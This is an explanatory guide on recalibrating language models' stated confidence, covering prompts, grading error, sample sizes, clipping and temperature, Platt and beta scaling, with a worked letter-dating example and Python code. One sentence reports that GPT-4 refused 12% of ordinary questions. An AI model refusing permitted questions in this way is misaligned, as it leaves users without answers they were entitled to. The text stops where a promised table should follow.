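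Asking for confidence at each step gave mixed results. Compared with reasoning first, it lowered GPT-3.5's ECE on law questions from 0.37 to 0.27 and raised its AUROC on questions about dates from 0.57 to 0.72, but it also raised its ECE on GSM8K from 0.10 to 0.22. No prompt was best in every case. The fresh chat gave the most consistent improvement for GPT-4, and asking for several guesses did for GPT-3.5. Telling ChatGPT that it was "confident" or "cautious" made almost no difference.

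### Models that reason before answering

Companies have since retired the commercial models in both studies, and many newer models reason at length without being told to. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts on three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. In half of the prompts, the model stated its confidence along with its answer, and in the other half, a second pass over the whole reasoning rated the answer. The table shows the mean AUROC.

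| When the model states its confidence | Instruction | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer | Just state it | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| With the answer | Check the reasoning first | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| With the answer | Reflect on how certain the answer is | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Second pass | Just state it | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Second pass | Check each step | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
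| Second pass | Look for hedging words | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The plain request matched the best result or came within 0.02 of it in every subject, and the second pass required extra computation. The models were moderately sized, and one of the three mathematics sets had only 60 problems, so small differences in the table mean little.

Averaging the confidences from several replies to the same prompt helped more than changing the prompt's wording. Del and colleagues had each model answer every question ten times, then averaged the stated confidences of the replies that gave the most common answer. Using eight replies instead of one raised the mean AUROC from 0.71 to 0.81 in mathematics, from 0.74 to 0.78 in science and from 0.69 to 0.73 in the humanities. An average of several round numbers can also fall between them, giving users more thresholds to choose from. This method requires the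 model to generate eight full answers per question.

Asking for confidence can also affect a model's reasoning. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which the wording of the request changed the reasoning and could lower accuracy or cause overconfidence on mathematics. Newer models can still be poorly calibrated. In Li and colleagues' own tests, DeepSeek-V3.2's stated confidences on mathematics had a mean ECE of between 32% and 40%. The amount of reasoning may matter too. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) varied it through instructions, such as one to answer directly, and argues that models learn to inflate their stated confidence as they reason.

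Asking for the percentage separately, after the answer is complete, avoids changing the answer. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) describes a method in which the model finishes its reasoning and answer, and a new turn then prompts it to choose one of ten phrases for its confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a separate pass shows the model the question, the options and its own answer, and the model chooses one of ten confidence classes. Asking separately also lets the archivist try several confidence questions on the same 200 answers without having to grade new ones.

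### Supplying distractors or past scores

Some newer prompts give the model more to consider before it states a number. Wang and Stengel-Eskin suspected that the mere presence of a claim raises a model's confidence in it, so they have the model propose alternative answers, called *distractors*. The model then rates its answer and each distractor in separate requests, and the user divides the confidence in the answer by the sum of all the ratings. If a model gives 60% to 1980 and 60% to 1990 as someone's year of birth, the corrected confidence in 1980 is 0.6 / 1.2 = 50%. If the sum is below 100%, the confidence stays as it was. A second, smaller model reduces the weight of distractors that repeat one another or don't contradict the answer.

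They used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that leading models often get wrong, to test a version that needs only text access. The table compares this version with a single reply that listed several guesses and their probabilities.

| Model | Way of asking | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Several guesses in one reply | 0.338 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4.1 | Separate ratings, divided by the total | 0.213 | 0.607 |
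| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Several guesses in one reply | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Separate ratings, divided by the total | 0.208 | 0.595 |

The separate ratings had a much lower ECE for both models, but AUROC was slightly worse for one and slightly better for the other. Each distractor also needs its own request, and a fitted map could provide most of the improvement without these extra requests.

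In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models practise first. Each model answered 50 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, stated its confidence in each answer, and received points by a proper scoring rule. With four options, a model that stated 90% confidence earned 55 points if it was correct and lost 87 if it was wrong. At 99%, it earned 60 or lost 187. The researchers put a record of all 50 rounds before each new question, including the scores and a note on whether the model had been overconfident. They then asked the model to think step by step. The table shows the effects of the record and the reasoning separately for three of their four models, averaged over three sets of questions.

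| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B: ECE | AUROC | o3-mini: ECE | AUROC | gpt-oss-20B: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.534 | 0.565 | 0.101 | 0.720 | 0.159 | 0.721 |
| Record of past scores | 0.474 | 0.606 | 0.080 | 0.684 | 0.149 | 0.692 |
| Step by step | 0.231 | 0.656 | 0.105 | 0.712 | 0.179 | 0.736 |
| Both | 0.176 | 0.652 | 0.087 | 0.684 | 0.139 | 0.701 |

Most of the improvement for Llama came from reasoning step by step, which also raised its accuracy from 39% to 68%. The other two are reasoning models, and step-by-step instructions hardly changed their accuracy. For them, the record of past scores lowered the ECE but also the AUROC, whereas a strictly increasing map would have lowered the ECE without changing the AUROC. The record may still suit someone who has no graded answers from their own task, because the practice game uses TruthfulQA's answer key.

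### Choosing a prompt when a map will follow

Someone who plans to fit a strictly increasing map should choose the prompt whose percentages best separate right answers from wrong ones and take many distinct values, because the map can't improve the order of the percentages. The ECE before fitting should not determine the choice. Accuracy should still count, because a prompt that produces more wrong answers leaves the user more of them to detect.

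One simple measure of distinctness is the share of answer pairs with different confidences. Wang and Stengel-Eskin use it to show how heavily confidences cluster. In the archive, two randomly chosen letters have different percentages 80% of the time. A model that states 100% on 68% of its answers, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the tests by Dai and Wang, can't score above about 54%.

The archivist could try two or three prompts on the same letters and compare their accuracy, AUROC and share of different pairs. Small differences are not reliable. With 116 right and 84 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.67 has a standard error of about 0.04, so a lead of 0.03 could easily be chance. Asking for the percentage separately, so that the prompts are compared on the same answers, removes some of this noise. Once the archivist has fitted a map, the prompt should stay fixed, because new wording can change what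 a stated 90% means.

AUROC can also be high when a confidence ignores the answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. A confidence that depended only on the difficulty of the question had an AUROC of 0.83. Such a percentage would help the archivist find letters that are hard to date, but it would be useless for ranking several guesses at the year of one letter.

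### The scale for the number

Most prompts use a scale from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1, but Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 worked better. They calculated a ratio that compares how well high and low confidences separate right answers from wrong ones with how well the model does the task itself. A ratio of 1 means the confidences capture all the available information. For all seven models, the ratio was higher with 0–20 than with 0–100, by 0.03 to 0.08. For GPT-5.2 it rose from 0.92 to 0.95, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.74 to 0.79. A 0–5 scale did worse than 0–20 for every model. A reply of 17 on the 0–20 scale converts to 85%.

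This gain is modest and was measured on three sets of questions, but the change is easy to try. Less familiar scales made results worse. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, GPT-5.2's ratio fell to 0.69, because the models clustered their replies near the top instead of spreading them across the range. When it ran from 3 to 38, 9% of GPT-5.2's replies and 21% of Qwen3-30B's were clearly outside it.

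In contrast, *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that a 0–100 scale worked better than 0–1 in prompts for models that grade other models' work. Letting the model discuss its uncertainty while reasoning also helped. The study compared the prompts on calibration, so it gives little guidance on which one ranks answers best.

Models can also state their confidence in words. Tian and colleagues let models choose from phrases such as "Likely" and "Almost certain", then converted each phrase to a probability using either a survey of what 123 people understood by it or the measured accuracy of the answers that had received it. For GPT-4 on SciQ, the ECE was 0.148 with the survey and 0.028 with the measured accuracies. The second conversion is already a fitted map, with one value per phrase. Overall, numbers did as well as words or better, and a list of ten phrases allows at most ten confidence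 levels.

### Replies without a usable number

A program that extracts the percentage from each reply can pick out the wrong number. If the archivist's program takes the first number in the reply, it may read the year 1874 as the confidence. A fixed format prevents this. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* has the model put its answer and confidence in a set form at the end, and *Calibrating LLM Judges* has it put the number between a pair of labels. The prompt should also state the scale, since a reply of "1" could mean 1% or complete certainty. Treating a number outside the scale as missing is safer than moving it to the nearest end, which would group it with the answers that have the highest or lowest confidence.

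Some replies will have no usable answer or percentage. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' *ConfidenceBench*, each model should have given 600 replies. The results include all 600 for every Claude model, but only 527 for GPT-5 Mini and 488 for GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 Nano's accuracy of 70.5% therefore leaves out nearly a fifth of its replies. Its accuracy would be 57% if all the missing replies were wrong and 76% if all were right.

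Del and colleagues discarded badly formatted replies but lost fewer than 1% of the questions, because they had ten replies to each. Wang and Stengel-Eskin left 86 of their 1,000 SimpleQA questions out of all their experiments because Gemini 2.5 Flash returned an error instead of an answer. That makes the comparison between methods fair, but an archivist can't leave letters out. If 19% of the letters come back without a percentage, coverage can't exceed 81%, however good the map is. Asking the model again may recover some of the missing percentages, provided the archivist follows the same procedure when collecting the graded answers and when using the map.

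Refusals need separate treatment, because a percentage attached to a refusal is ambiguous. If a model replies that a letter can't be dated and adds "95%", the number probably describes its confidence in the refusal. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, identified refusals by searching for words of apology, denial or abstention, and people who checked the results largely agreed with them. GPT-4 refused 65% of questions that rest on false premises or ask about things that don't exist, but it also refused 12% of ordinary questions.

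In the leading commercial models, refusals were more common where the stated confidence was low. Dropping refusals therefore removes mostly low-confidence replies from the calibration set, and the map has less data there. The archivist should record refusals as a separate category, send those letters to a person, and fit the map only on replies that contain a year.

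## Collecting and grading the answers to fit on

Once the prompt is settled, the archivist needs a set of letters whose true years are known. Mistakes in choosing the letters or grading the model's answers carry over into the fitted map, and a more complex formula can't remove them.

### Drawing the letters and fixing the setup

The calibration letters should be a random sample of the letters that the model will date, because the first 200 in the catalogue might all come from one family or one decade. A public set of questions is a poor substitute for these letters, because overconfidence depends heavily on difficulty. The mix matters even within one kind of question. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, the confidences on questions with three to five options were 5 points too low on average, but 22 points too low for Japanese texts and 15 points too high for Arabic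 ones. A map fitted on a sample with too many Japanese texts would raise the other confidences too much.

The archivist can safely depart from plain random sampling by having the model date all ten thousand letters first, then grading extra letters at the percentages it rarely states. The map estimates accuracy at each stated percentage, so picking letters by that percentage doesn't bias it. Picking letters by difficulty, such as grading extra letters in bad handwriting, would make accuracy at every confidence level look worse than it is in the whole collection. After sampling by confidence level, the archivist must weight each level by its share of the collection when calculating overall accuracy or ECE.

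The model should run exactly as it will in use, with the same prompt, version and sampling settings. The *sampling temperature* controls how randomly the model picks each token and is unrelated to temperature scaling. Shen set it to zero, which makes replies as repeatable as possible. A dated version identifier is safer than a general name, because a supplier can change the model that a general name refers to.

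The archivist should also save every raw reply. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, had thirteen models read short answers by other models and state a probability, from 0 to 1, that each was correct. Their program recorded 0.5 for any reply without a number, but at first it didn't log which replies these were. Afrin and Shihab had to rerun the models to discover that one had failed to give a number 21% of the time.

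### Exact match, unit tests or a second model

The simplest grading rule is exact match, which suits years and multiple-choice letters. It works badly for names and phrases, since "J. S. Mill" does not match "John Stuart Mill" in the answer key. For computer code, the usual rule is to run unit tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the right output.

Longer answers have no obvious grading rule. For summaries, Afrin and Shihab measured word overlap with a reference summary, passed those that scored at least 0.30, and sent those between 0.15 and 0.30 to a small language model. About 65% of the summaries fell in that range, so the small model graded most of them. When they used a fixed overlap threshold alone, only 13 of the 40 grades stayed the same. At least one of the two rules must be wrong much of the time, and any recalibration map fitted to its grades would be wrong too.

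A second model can also grade short answers. Tian and colleagues found that exact matching marked too many correct answers wrong, so they gave a grader the question, the true answer and the model's answer, and asked whether the two answers meant the same thing. They used GPT-3.5 as the grader for two of their three question sets, but switched to GPT-4 for TriviaQA because GPT-3.5 disagreed too often with a human grader. Grading errors can be rare. *Pinocchio* used fixed rules on fifteen question sets and GPT-5-mini on five, and an audit of 12,972 grades found 18 questionable ones. The disagreement on TriviaQA is still a good reason to check a sample of the grades by hand.

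### What a 5% grading error does to the curve

Suppose the grader wrongly fails a share e of the correct answers and wrongly passes a share f of the wrong ones. If the true accuracy at some stated level is q, the accuracy that the archivist observes is on average

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)f.

A strict grader that rejects 5% of correct answers and passes no wrong ones (e = 5%, f = 0) multiplies every accuracy on the curve by 0.95. The table treats the archive's observed accuracies as the true ones and shows the accuracies that would be measured with this grader and with one that also passes 5% of wrong answers.

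| Stated confidence | True accuracy | Fails 5% of correct answers | Also passes 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 28.5% | 32% |
| 70% | 45% | 42.8% | 45.5% |
| 80% | 40% | 38% | 41% |
| 90% | 60% | 57% | 59% |
| 95% | 70% | 66.5% | 68% |
| 100% | 80% | 76% | 77% |

The strict grader lowers the whole curve, most of all at the top, where the archivist makes decisions. An archivist who tolerates one error in five could accept the 30 letters with a stated confidence of 100% if the grades were correct. With the strict grader, no confidence level reaches 80% measured accuracy, so the archivist would review every letter. A grader that marks some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct flattens the curve towards the middle.

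If the archivist knows e and f, solving for q gives the true accuracy:

q = (observed accuracy − f) / (1 − e − f).

Estimating e and f requires hand-checking some answers that the grader passed and some that it failed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops a correction for this bias, with confidence intervals and a method for deciding how many answers of each type to check.

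With e = f = 30%, the correction's denominator is 0.4, so a chance error of one point in the observed accuracy becomes an error of 2.5 points in q. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that such corrections depend critically on the grader's quality, and that applying error rates measured on one model's answers to another model can reverse which of the two looks better. The formula also assumes that e and f are the same at every stated confidence level. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) leaves error rates that vary with difficulty to future work. If the grader fails more correct answers on hard letters, where stated confidence is probably lower, a single correction will be too small there and too large at the highest confidence levels.

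An experiment with deliberately wrong labels shows a similar drop. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a model trained on clean labels had a mean confidence 6.6 points above its accuracy. With 10% label noise, mean confidence was 4.6 points below accuracy, and with 20% it was 12.3 points below. The labels for training the model and for fitting its temperatures came from the same file, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the fit.

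### An answer key with a pattern

Accurate grades can still overstate what a model knows. Before Shen shuffled the options, the correct one came first in all 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. A weak model that tended to choose the first option would therefore have had too high an observed accuracy at every stated confidence level, and any map fitted to those results would have produced percentages that were too high.

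Shen based the new answer order on each question's text so that anyone could reproduce it. After the reordering, the correct answer was A in 203 questions, B in 223, C in 200 and D in 191, and a program that always answers A scored 24.8% instead of 100%. Shen recommends this check for anyone who grades TruthfulQA by letter. With any multiple-choice set, it takes a few minutes to count how often each position is correct and score a program that always picks the same one. The archive could have a similar flaw if the file names of the already dated letters contain the year and the model can see them.

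### Splitting by question

The answers used to fit a map should come from different questions than the answers used to test it. In *Pinocchio*, seven models answered the same questions, and the researchers kept all replies to one question on the same side of the split. Their calibrator is a network that reads the question and the reply, so it could otherwise have recognized questions from the fit during the test. A map that receives only a percentage can't do that, but shared questions still make it look better than it is. Suppose the archivist asks about each letter ten times, and for one letter the model gives the same correct year at 60% every time. If five of these replies go into the fit and five into the test, the first five raise the fitted accuracy at 60%, and the other five make that increase look justified, even though all ten come from one letter the model happened to get right.

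Repeated replies also make the sample look larger than it is. Ten replies to each of 20 letters make 200 replies, but if the model repeats itself, they contain no more information than 20. The archivist should therefore split the replies by letter, or by bundle if the letters in a bundle share clues to their date.

Near-copies are harder to spot than repeated questions. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* used seven sets of questions, all written by one language model, and couldn't rule out near-copies. With a random split, the fitted temperatures cut the calibration error, averaged over types of question, from 0.143 to 0.073. Fitted on six sets and tested on the seventh, they cut it only to 0.099. Across 33 versions of the model, fitting helped 31 with a random split and 21 with a whole set held out. The seventh set also differed from the others in subject, so near-copies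 can explain only part of the difference.

### How many answers

The accuracy observed on n answers has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the true accuracy. For 20 answers at 80% accuracy, this is √(0.16/20) = 0.089, or about 9 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers. In the archive, accuracy falls from 45% at a stated confidence of 70% to 40% at a stated confidence of 80%, but this 5-point difference has a standard error of about 14 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

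A smooth map with one or two parameters needs fewer answers than a separate estimate for each level, because every answer helps fit the same curve. The table shows how many answers four studies used to fit such maps to stated confidences.

| Study | Answers per fit | Map | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pinocchio* | Half of 1,953 | Platt | ECE fell from 0.299 to 0.034 |
| Shen | 200 | Platt | ECE of 0.015 to 0.116 on new questions |
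| Tian and colleagues | 200, or about 163 for TruthfulQA | Temperature | Fairly stable temperatures from one fifth of the data to the next |
| Afrin and Shihab | 24 | Platt | Slope below 0.01 in 20.3% of fits |

The last row shows what happens with too few answers. Platt scaling multiplies the logit by a slope, and a slope near zero gives nearly every answer the same probability, which is the accuracy of the sample. Afrin and Shihab didn't allow negative slopes, and they attribute the near-zero ones to samples in which almost all the answers were right or almost all were wrong. Such samples can give a slope near zero because the best slope is positive only if the right answers have a higher average logit than the wrong ones. If 22 of 24 answers are right, the average for the wrong ones depends on only two answers, and if the model happened to state 95% on both, the best allowed slope may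 be zero.

The number of wrong answers therefore matters as much as the total. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, varied the size of the calibration set on mathematics problems and found that 50 answers gave much of the improvement. A harder set of problems needed fewer. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 82% of the easier set and 35% of the harder set correctly, so 50 answers would include about nine mistakes on the easier set and more than thirty on the harder one. The model's answers on the archive's 200 letters include 84 mistakes, which is plenty, but a model that is right 97% of the time would make only about six mistakes in 200 answers.

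Ma and colleagues used token probabilities, and the most detailed comparison of label counts, *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, also used probabilities that a model doesn't write as text. To remove more than a third of the calibration error, temperature scaling needed 10 graded answers of each question type, Platt scaling 20, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. Stated percentages take far fewer distinct values, so these counts may not carry over exactly, but the order probably does, because more flexible maps have more to estimate.

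For the archive, 200 letters are enough to fit a smooth curve but not to estimate accuracy precisely at the highest confidence level. The accuracy of 80% at a stated 100% is based on 30 letters and has a standard error of 7 points. Reducing that error to 3 points takes about 180 letters at that level. With random sampling, the archivist would have to grade about 1,200 letters to find that many, but sampling by stated confidence would require grading only those 180.

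### Refusals and replies without a percentage

Suppose 20 more replies give a year but no readable percentage. Leaving them out doesn't bias the map as long as letters that get such replies also go to a person when the map is in use, because the map is then fitted on the same kind of replies that it will correct.

The alternative is to assign failed replies a fixed confidence, usually 50%. This creates a level that the model never stated. If 14 of the 20 years are right, accuracy at this level is 70%, higher than at a stated 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%, and the Platt curve becomes flatter. If only two are right, it becomes steeper. Temperature scaling is unaffected, because the logit of 50% is 0 and stays 0 when divided by any temperature. Afrin and Shihab compared the two treatments, and leaving out the failed replies changed their average Brier scores by at most 0.008. But most of their failures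 came from two of eight models, so an average over all eight is weak evidence of the effect on those two.

Refusals do more damage if the archivist marks them as wrong answers. Ten refusals with "95%" attached would lower the observed accuracy at that level from 70% (28 of 40) to 56% (28 of 50). *Pinocchio* marked refusals as wrong, which suits a tool for flagging any reply that fails to answer. Marking refusals wrong but giving them 0% confidence makes calibration look better instead. Twenty of them would lower the archive's ECE from 0.29 to 0.26 without improving any dates.

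Recovering more percentages is better than either treatment. Shen first looked for the exact format that the prompt had requested, then applied a looser rule to the replies that didn't match. The smallest Llama model followed the format in only 28% of its replies, but 72% contained a usable confidence. Changing the prompt has less predictable effects. Afrin and Shihab tried three wordings with the same meaning, and the share of replies without a number ranged from 2% to 11%. Forcing the models to write only digits almost eliminated failures in two models, but two others that had rarely failed before then failed on 92 and 112 of 320 replies.

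## Fitting a smooth curve: temperature, Platt and beta scaling

The archivist now has 200 letters, each with a stated confidence and a grade of right or wrong. A smooth map is a curve with one, two or three adjustable numbers, called parameters. Fitting it means choosing the parameter values that make the curve best match the grades.

### The three formulas

The formulas are easiest to follow in *odds*, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. A stated 90% has odds of 9. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. In the table, p is the stated confidence, x is its logit, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a logit back into a probability.

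| Map | Corrected probability | Corrected odds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(x / T) | odds^(1/T) |
| Platt scaling | σ(ax + b) | e^b × odds^a |
| Beta scaling | σ(a₁ ln p − a₂ ln(1 − p) + c) | e^c × p^a₁ / (1 − p)^a₂ |

A temperature above 1 pulls every percentage towards 50%. With T = 2, the corrected odds are the square root of the stated odds, so 90% (odds of 9) becomes 75% (odds of 3). A temperature below 1 pushes percentages away from 50%, so T = 0.5 turns 90% into 98.8%. A stated 50% stays the same at any temperature, because its odds are 1 and 1 raised to any power is 1.

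In Platt scaling, a takes the place of 1/T, and adding b multiplies all the odds by the same factor. A negative b therefore makes every percentage, including a stated 50%, lower than it would be with b = 0. Temperature scaling is the special case b = 0, and if a is also 1, the percentages don't change.

Beta scaling has separate parameters for low and high confidences. On a graph with logits on both axes, temperature scaling is a straight line through the origin and Platt scaling is any rising straight line. According to *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022), beta scaling is roughly two straight segments joined together. Its slope at a stated confidence p is a₁(1 − p) + a₂p, so a₁ matters most near 0% and a₂ most near 100%. If a₁ = a₂, beta scaling is the same as Platt scaling.

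### Minimising log loss

The usual way to choose the parameters is to minimise the *log loss* on the graded answers:

log loss = −(1/n) Σ [y ln ĉ + (1 − y) ln(1 − ĉ)]

Here ĉ is the corrected probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss for each answer is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the map assigned to the outcome. An answer at 50% has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, whether it is right or wrong. An answer at 99% has a loss of 0.01 if it is right and 4.6 if it is wrong.

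Log loss and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) describes a fit that minimises squared error instead of log loss, which is also sound. Minimising ECE is riskier, because a map that gives all 200 letters the same 58% has an ECE of zero on them.

At the lowest log loss, Platt scaling satisfies two equations:

Σ (ĉ − y) = 0 and Σ (ĉ − y)x = 0.

Temperature scaling has only one parameter, and fitting it does not guarantee that the average corrected probability equals the accuracy on the calibration set, so the average can still be too high.

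Platt scaling takes a few lines of Python. The code below uses the scikit-learn library and assumes that `stated` holds the percentages and `correct` holds the grades as 1 or 0.

```python
import numpy as np
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression

p = np.clip(stated / 100, 0.01, 0.99)
x = np.log(p / (1 - p)).reshape(-1, 1)
fit = LogisticRegression(C=1e6).fit(x, correct)
a, b = fit.coef_[0, 0], fit.intercept_[0]
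```

The `clip` step changes a stated 100% to 99%, for reasons given below. By default, the library applies a penalty on the slope, and the large value of `C` almost switches it off.

Platt scaling on the archive gives a = 0.54 and b = −0.89. A stated 90% has odds of 9, and 9^0.54 is 3.28. Multiplying by e^−0.89, which is 0.41, gives odds of 1.35, or 57%. Temperature scaling gives T = 4.6. The table shows all three maps on the archive's six levels.

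| Stated confidence | Observed accuracy | Temperature | Platt | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 52% | 34% | 30% |
| 70% | 45% | 55% | 39% | 38% |
| 80% | 40% | 58% | 47% | 47% |
| 90% | 60% | 62% | 57% | 59% |
| 95% | 70% | 66% | 67% | 67% |
| 100% | 80% | 73% | 83% | 82% |
| Mean: 87% | 58% | 62% | 58% | 58% |
| Brier score: 0.310 | 0.221 | 0.232 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

Platt scaling lowers the Brier score from 0.310 to 0.223, very close to 0.221, the lowest possible score for these six levels. These scores come from the same 200 answers used to fit the curve, so they slightly understate the error to expect on new answers. The curve also smooths out the dip in accuracy at 80%.

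*Beyond sigmoids* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) shows that an S-shaped curve is exactly right if the scores of right answers and wrong answers each follow a bell curve with the same variance. The slope a is then the distance between the two means divided by that variance. In the archive, the mean logit is 2.61 for right answers and 1.92 for wrong ones, and the variance within each group is about 1.33. The ratio is 0.69/1.33 = 0.52, close to the fitted 0.54 even though the stated percentages take only six round values and so don't follow a bell curve.

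The slope of 0.54 has a standard error of about 0.14, but the curve still gives steadier estimates than the accuracy observed at each level separately. For a stated 90%, the curve's corrected value of 57% has a standard error of about 4 points, compared with 6 points for the observed 60%. That gain depends on the curve having roughly the right shape. The curve would also raise any stated confidence below about 13%, but the 200 grades include no data in that range to test this.

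### What a third parameter adds

Beta scaling does no better than Platt scaling on the archive. Its fitted parameters are a₁ = 1.38, a₂ = 0.44 and c = −0.53. The data hardly determine a₁, whose standard error is about 2.2, because a₁ matters mostly at low stated confidence and the archive has nothing below 60%. Most language models' percentages also cluster at high values.

Kull and colleagues designed beta scaling for classifiers that push their scores towards 0 and 1. They tested it on 41 standard datasets with seven kinds of classifier, none of them language models. It was never significantly worse than the other methods, and for four of the seven kinds of classifier it was significantly better than an S-shaped curve fitted to raw scores. They also tested a version with a₁ = a₂, which is Platt scaling on the logit. The full version was the best or not significantly worse than the best.

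These results make beta scaling a reasonable choice for a model that states percentages across the whole scale. However, the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that beta scaling can produce only certain curve shapes, so a badly distorted classifier may need a method that assumes no particular shape.

Fitting beta scaling is no harder than fitting Platt scaling, because it is an ordinary logistic regression on two inputs, ln p and −ln(1 − p). The only complication is that a₁ or a₂ can come out negative, which would make part of the curve slope downward. Kull and colleagues suggest dropping the input with the negative parameter and fitting again. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) keeps both parameters positive by writing each as e raised to some number.

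### Two methods called Platt scaling

Researchers use the name "Platt scaling" for two maps. One is σ(ax + b) on the logit, as above. The other is σ(ap + b) on the raw confidence p, which is closer to the original 1999 method. *Pinocchio* fits the raw version to stated confidence, and *Influences on LLM Calibration* fits it to a model's own probabilities. *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies* (2025) uses the logit version.

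The raw version needs no clipping, because a stated 100% is p = 1. On the archive, it turns the six levels into 24%, 35%, 49%, 62%, 68% and 74%, with a Brier score of 0.225. That is almost as good as the logit version, but the top level, where the archivist makes decisions, is 6 points too low, compared with 3 points too high for the logit version. The raw version can't leave calibrated percentages unchanged, because no values of a and b turn an S-shaped curve in p into a diagonal line. Kull and colleagues warn that it can therefore make a well-calibrated classifier worse. The 2021 survey repeats this criticism, which does not apply to Platt scaling on the logit.

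By default, scikit-learn adds a penalty that pulls the slope towards zero, and this matters more for the raw version. When confidence runs from 0 to 1, the penalty would cut the raw version's slope on the archive from 5.5 to about 1.9, and the corrected probabilities would then run only from 45% to 64%. On the logit, the same penalty changes the slope a only from 0.54 to 0.53. It also has almost no effect on the raw version if confidence runs from 0 to 100, because the slope is then a hundred times smaller.

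A mild penalty can help when there are few graded answers. If every right answer has a higher stated confidence than every wrong one, which can happen by luck in a small sample, the log loss keeps falling as the slope grows and there is no best value. The code in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* pulls the parameters towards a = 1 and b = 0, so with little data its map stays close to the original percentages. Pulling the slope towards zero instead moves all the percentages towards the sample's average accuracy. The better choice depends on whether the original percentages or the average accuracy would be the better guess before seeing the grades. For a model known to be very overconfident, it may well be the average accuracy.

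### Clipping 0% and 100%

Because a stated 100% has an infinite logit, any temperature leaves it at 100%, and so does Platt scaling with any positive a. Six of the archive's 30 answers at 100% are wrong, so the log loss would be infinite. A stated 0% causes the same problem if the answer is right. Fitting on the logit therefore requires *clipping* these values, which means replacing them with values slightly below 100% or above 0%.

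Programmers often clip with a tiny margin such as one millionth, which turns 100% into 99.9999%. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) clip their scores this way in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* before fitting a probability distribution to them. For a map on the logit, the size of the margin matters a great deal, even though 99.9999% is nearly 100%. The logit of 99% is 4.6 and the logit of 99.9999% is 13.8, while the logits of the archive's other levels all lie between 0.4 and 2.9. The table shows Platt scaling on the same 200 answers with four clipping values.

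| 100% clipped to | a | b | Corrected 60% | Corrected 95% | Corrected 100% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.54 | −0.89 | 34% | 67% | 83% | 0.223 |
| 99.5% | 0.46 | −0.74 | 36% | 65% | 84% | 0.224 |
| 99.9% | 0.32 | −0.49 | 41% | 61% | 85% | 0.226 |
| 99.9999% | 0.13 | −0.10 | 49% | 57% | 84% | 0.231 |

Changing the clipping value hardly affects the corrected value for 100%, but it moves the other levels a lot. The curve has to give about 80% at the clipped point, so it gets flatter as that point moves closer to 100%. In the limit, it would give 80% to answers stated at 100% and 54% to all others. The fitted temperature also rises, from 4.6 when clipping at 99% to 9.0 at 99.9999%, so a temperature means little without its clipping value.

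For a model that states whole percentages, 99% or 99.5% is a sensible clipping value. If the model also states 99% on some answers, 99.5% is better, because clipping to 99% would give answers stated at 99% and 100% the same corrected value. The archivist could also compare several clipping values by their log loss on answers held out from the fit. The chosen value is part of the map, so the archivist must apply the same one to new letters.

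### What a temperature cannot do

Temperature scaling with T = 4.6 lowers a stated 60% to 52%, but only 30% of the archive's letters at that level are right. A higher temperature would move the value closer to 50%, but never below it. The 70 letters stated at 60%, 70% or 80% have a combined accuracy of 40%, so no temperature can correct them as a group.

Shen proves a general version of this limit. Suppose that every stated confidence is above 50% and the model's accuracy is below 50%. The logit of any number above 50% is positive, and dividing a positive number by a positive T leaves it positive. Every corrected confidence is therefore still above 50%, and so is their average. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, because gaps within and between groups can only cancel in that difference. The result is

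ECE ≥ mean corrected confidence − accuracy > 0.5 − accuracy,

whatever the temperature. A model with 25% accuracy that always states more than 50% will have an ECE above 0.25 after temperature scaling. Platt scaling avoids the limit because a negative b can lower any percentage below 50%.

Shen tested eleven small models on two sets of questions. In eight of the 22 combinations, the search for the best temperature reached its upper limit of 100, which turns a stated 95% into 50.7%. The table shows these eight, with the limit from the formula.

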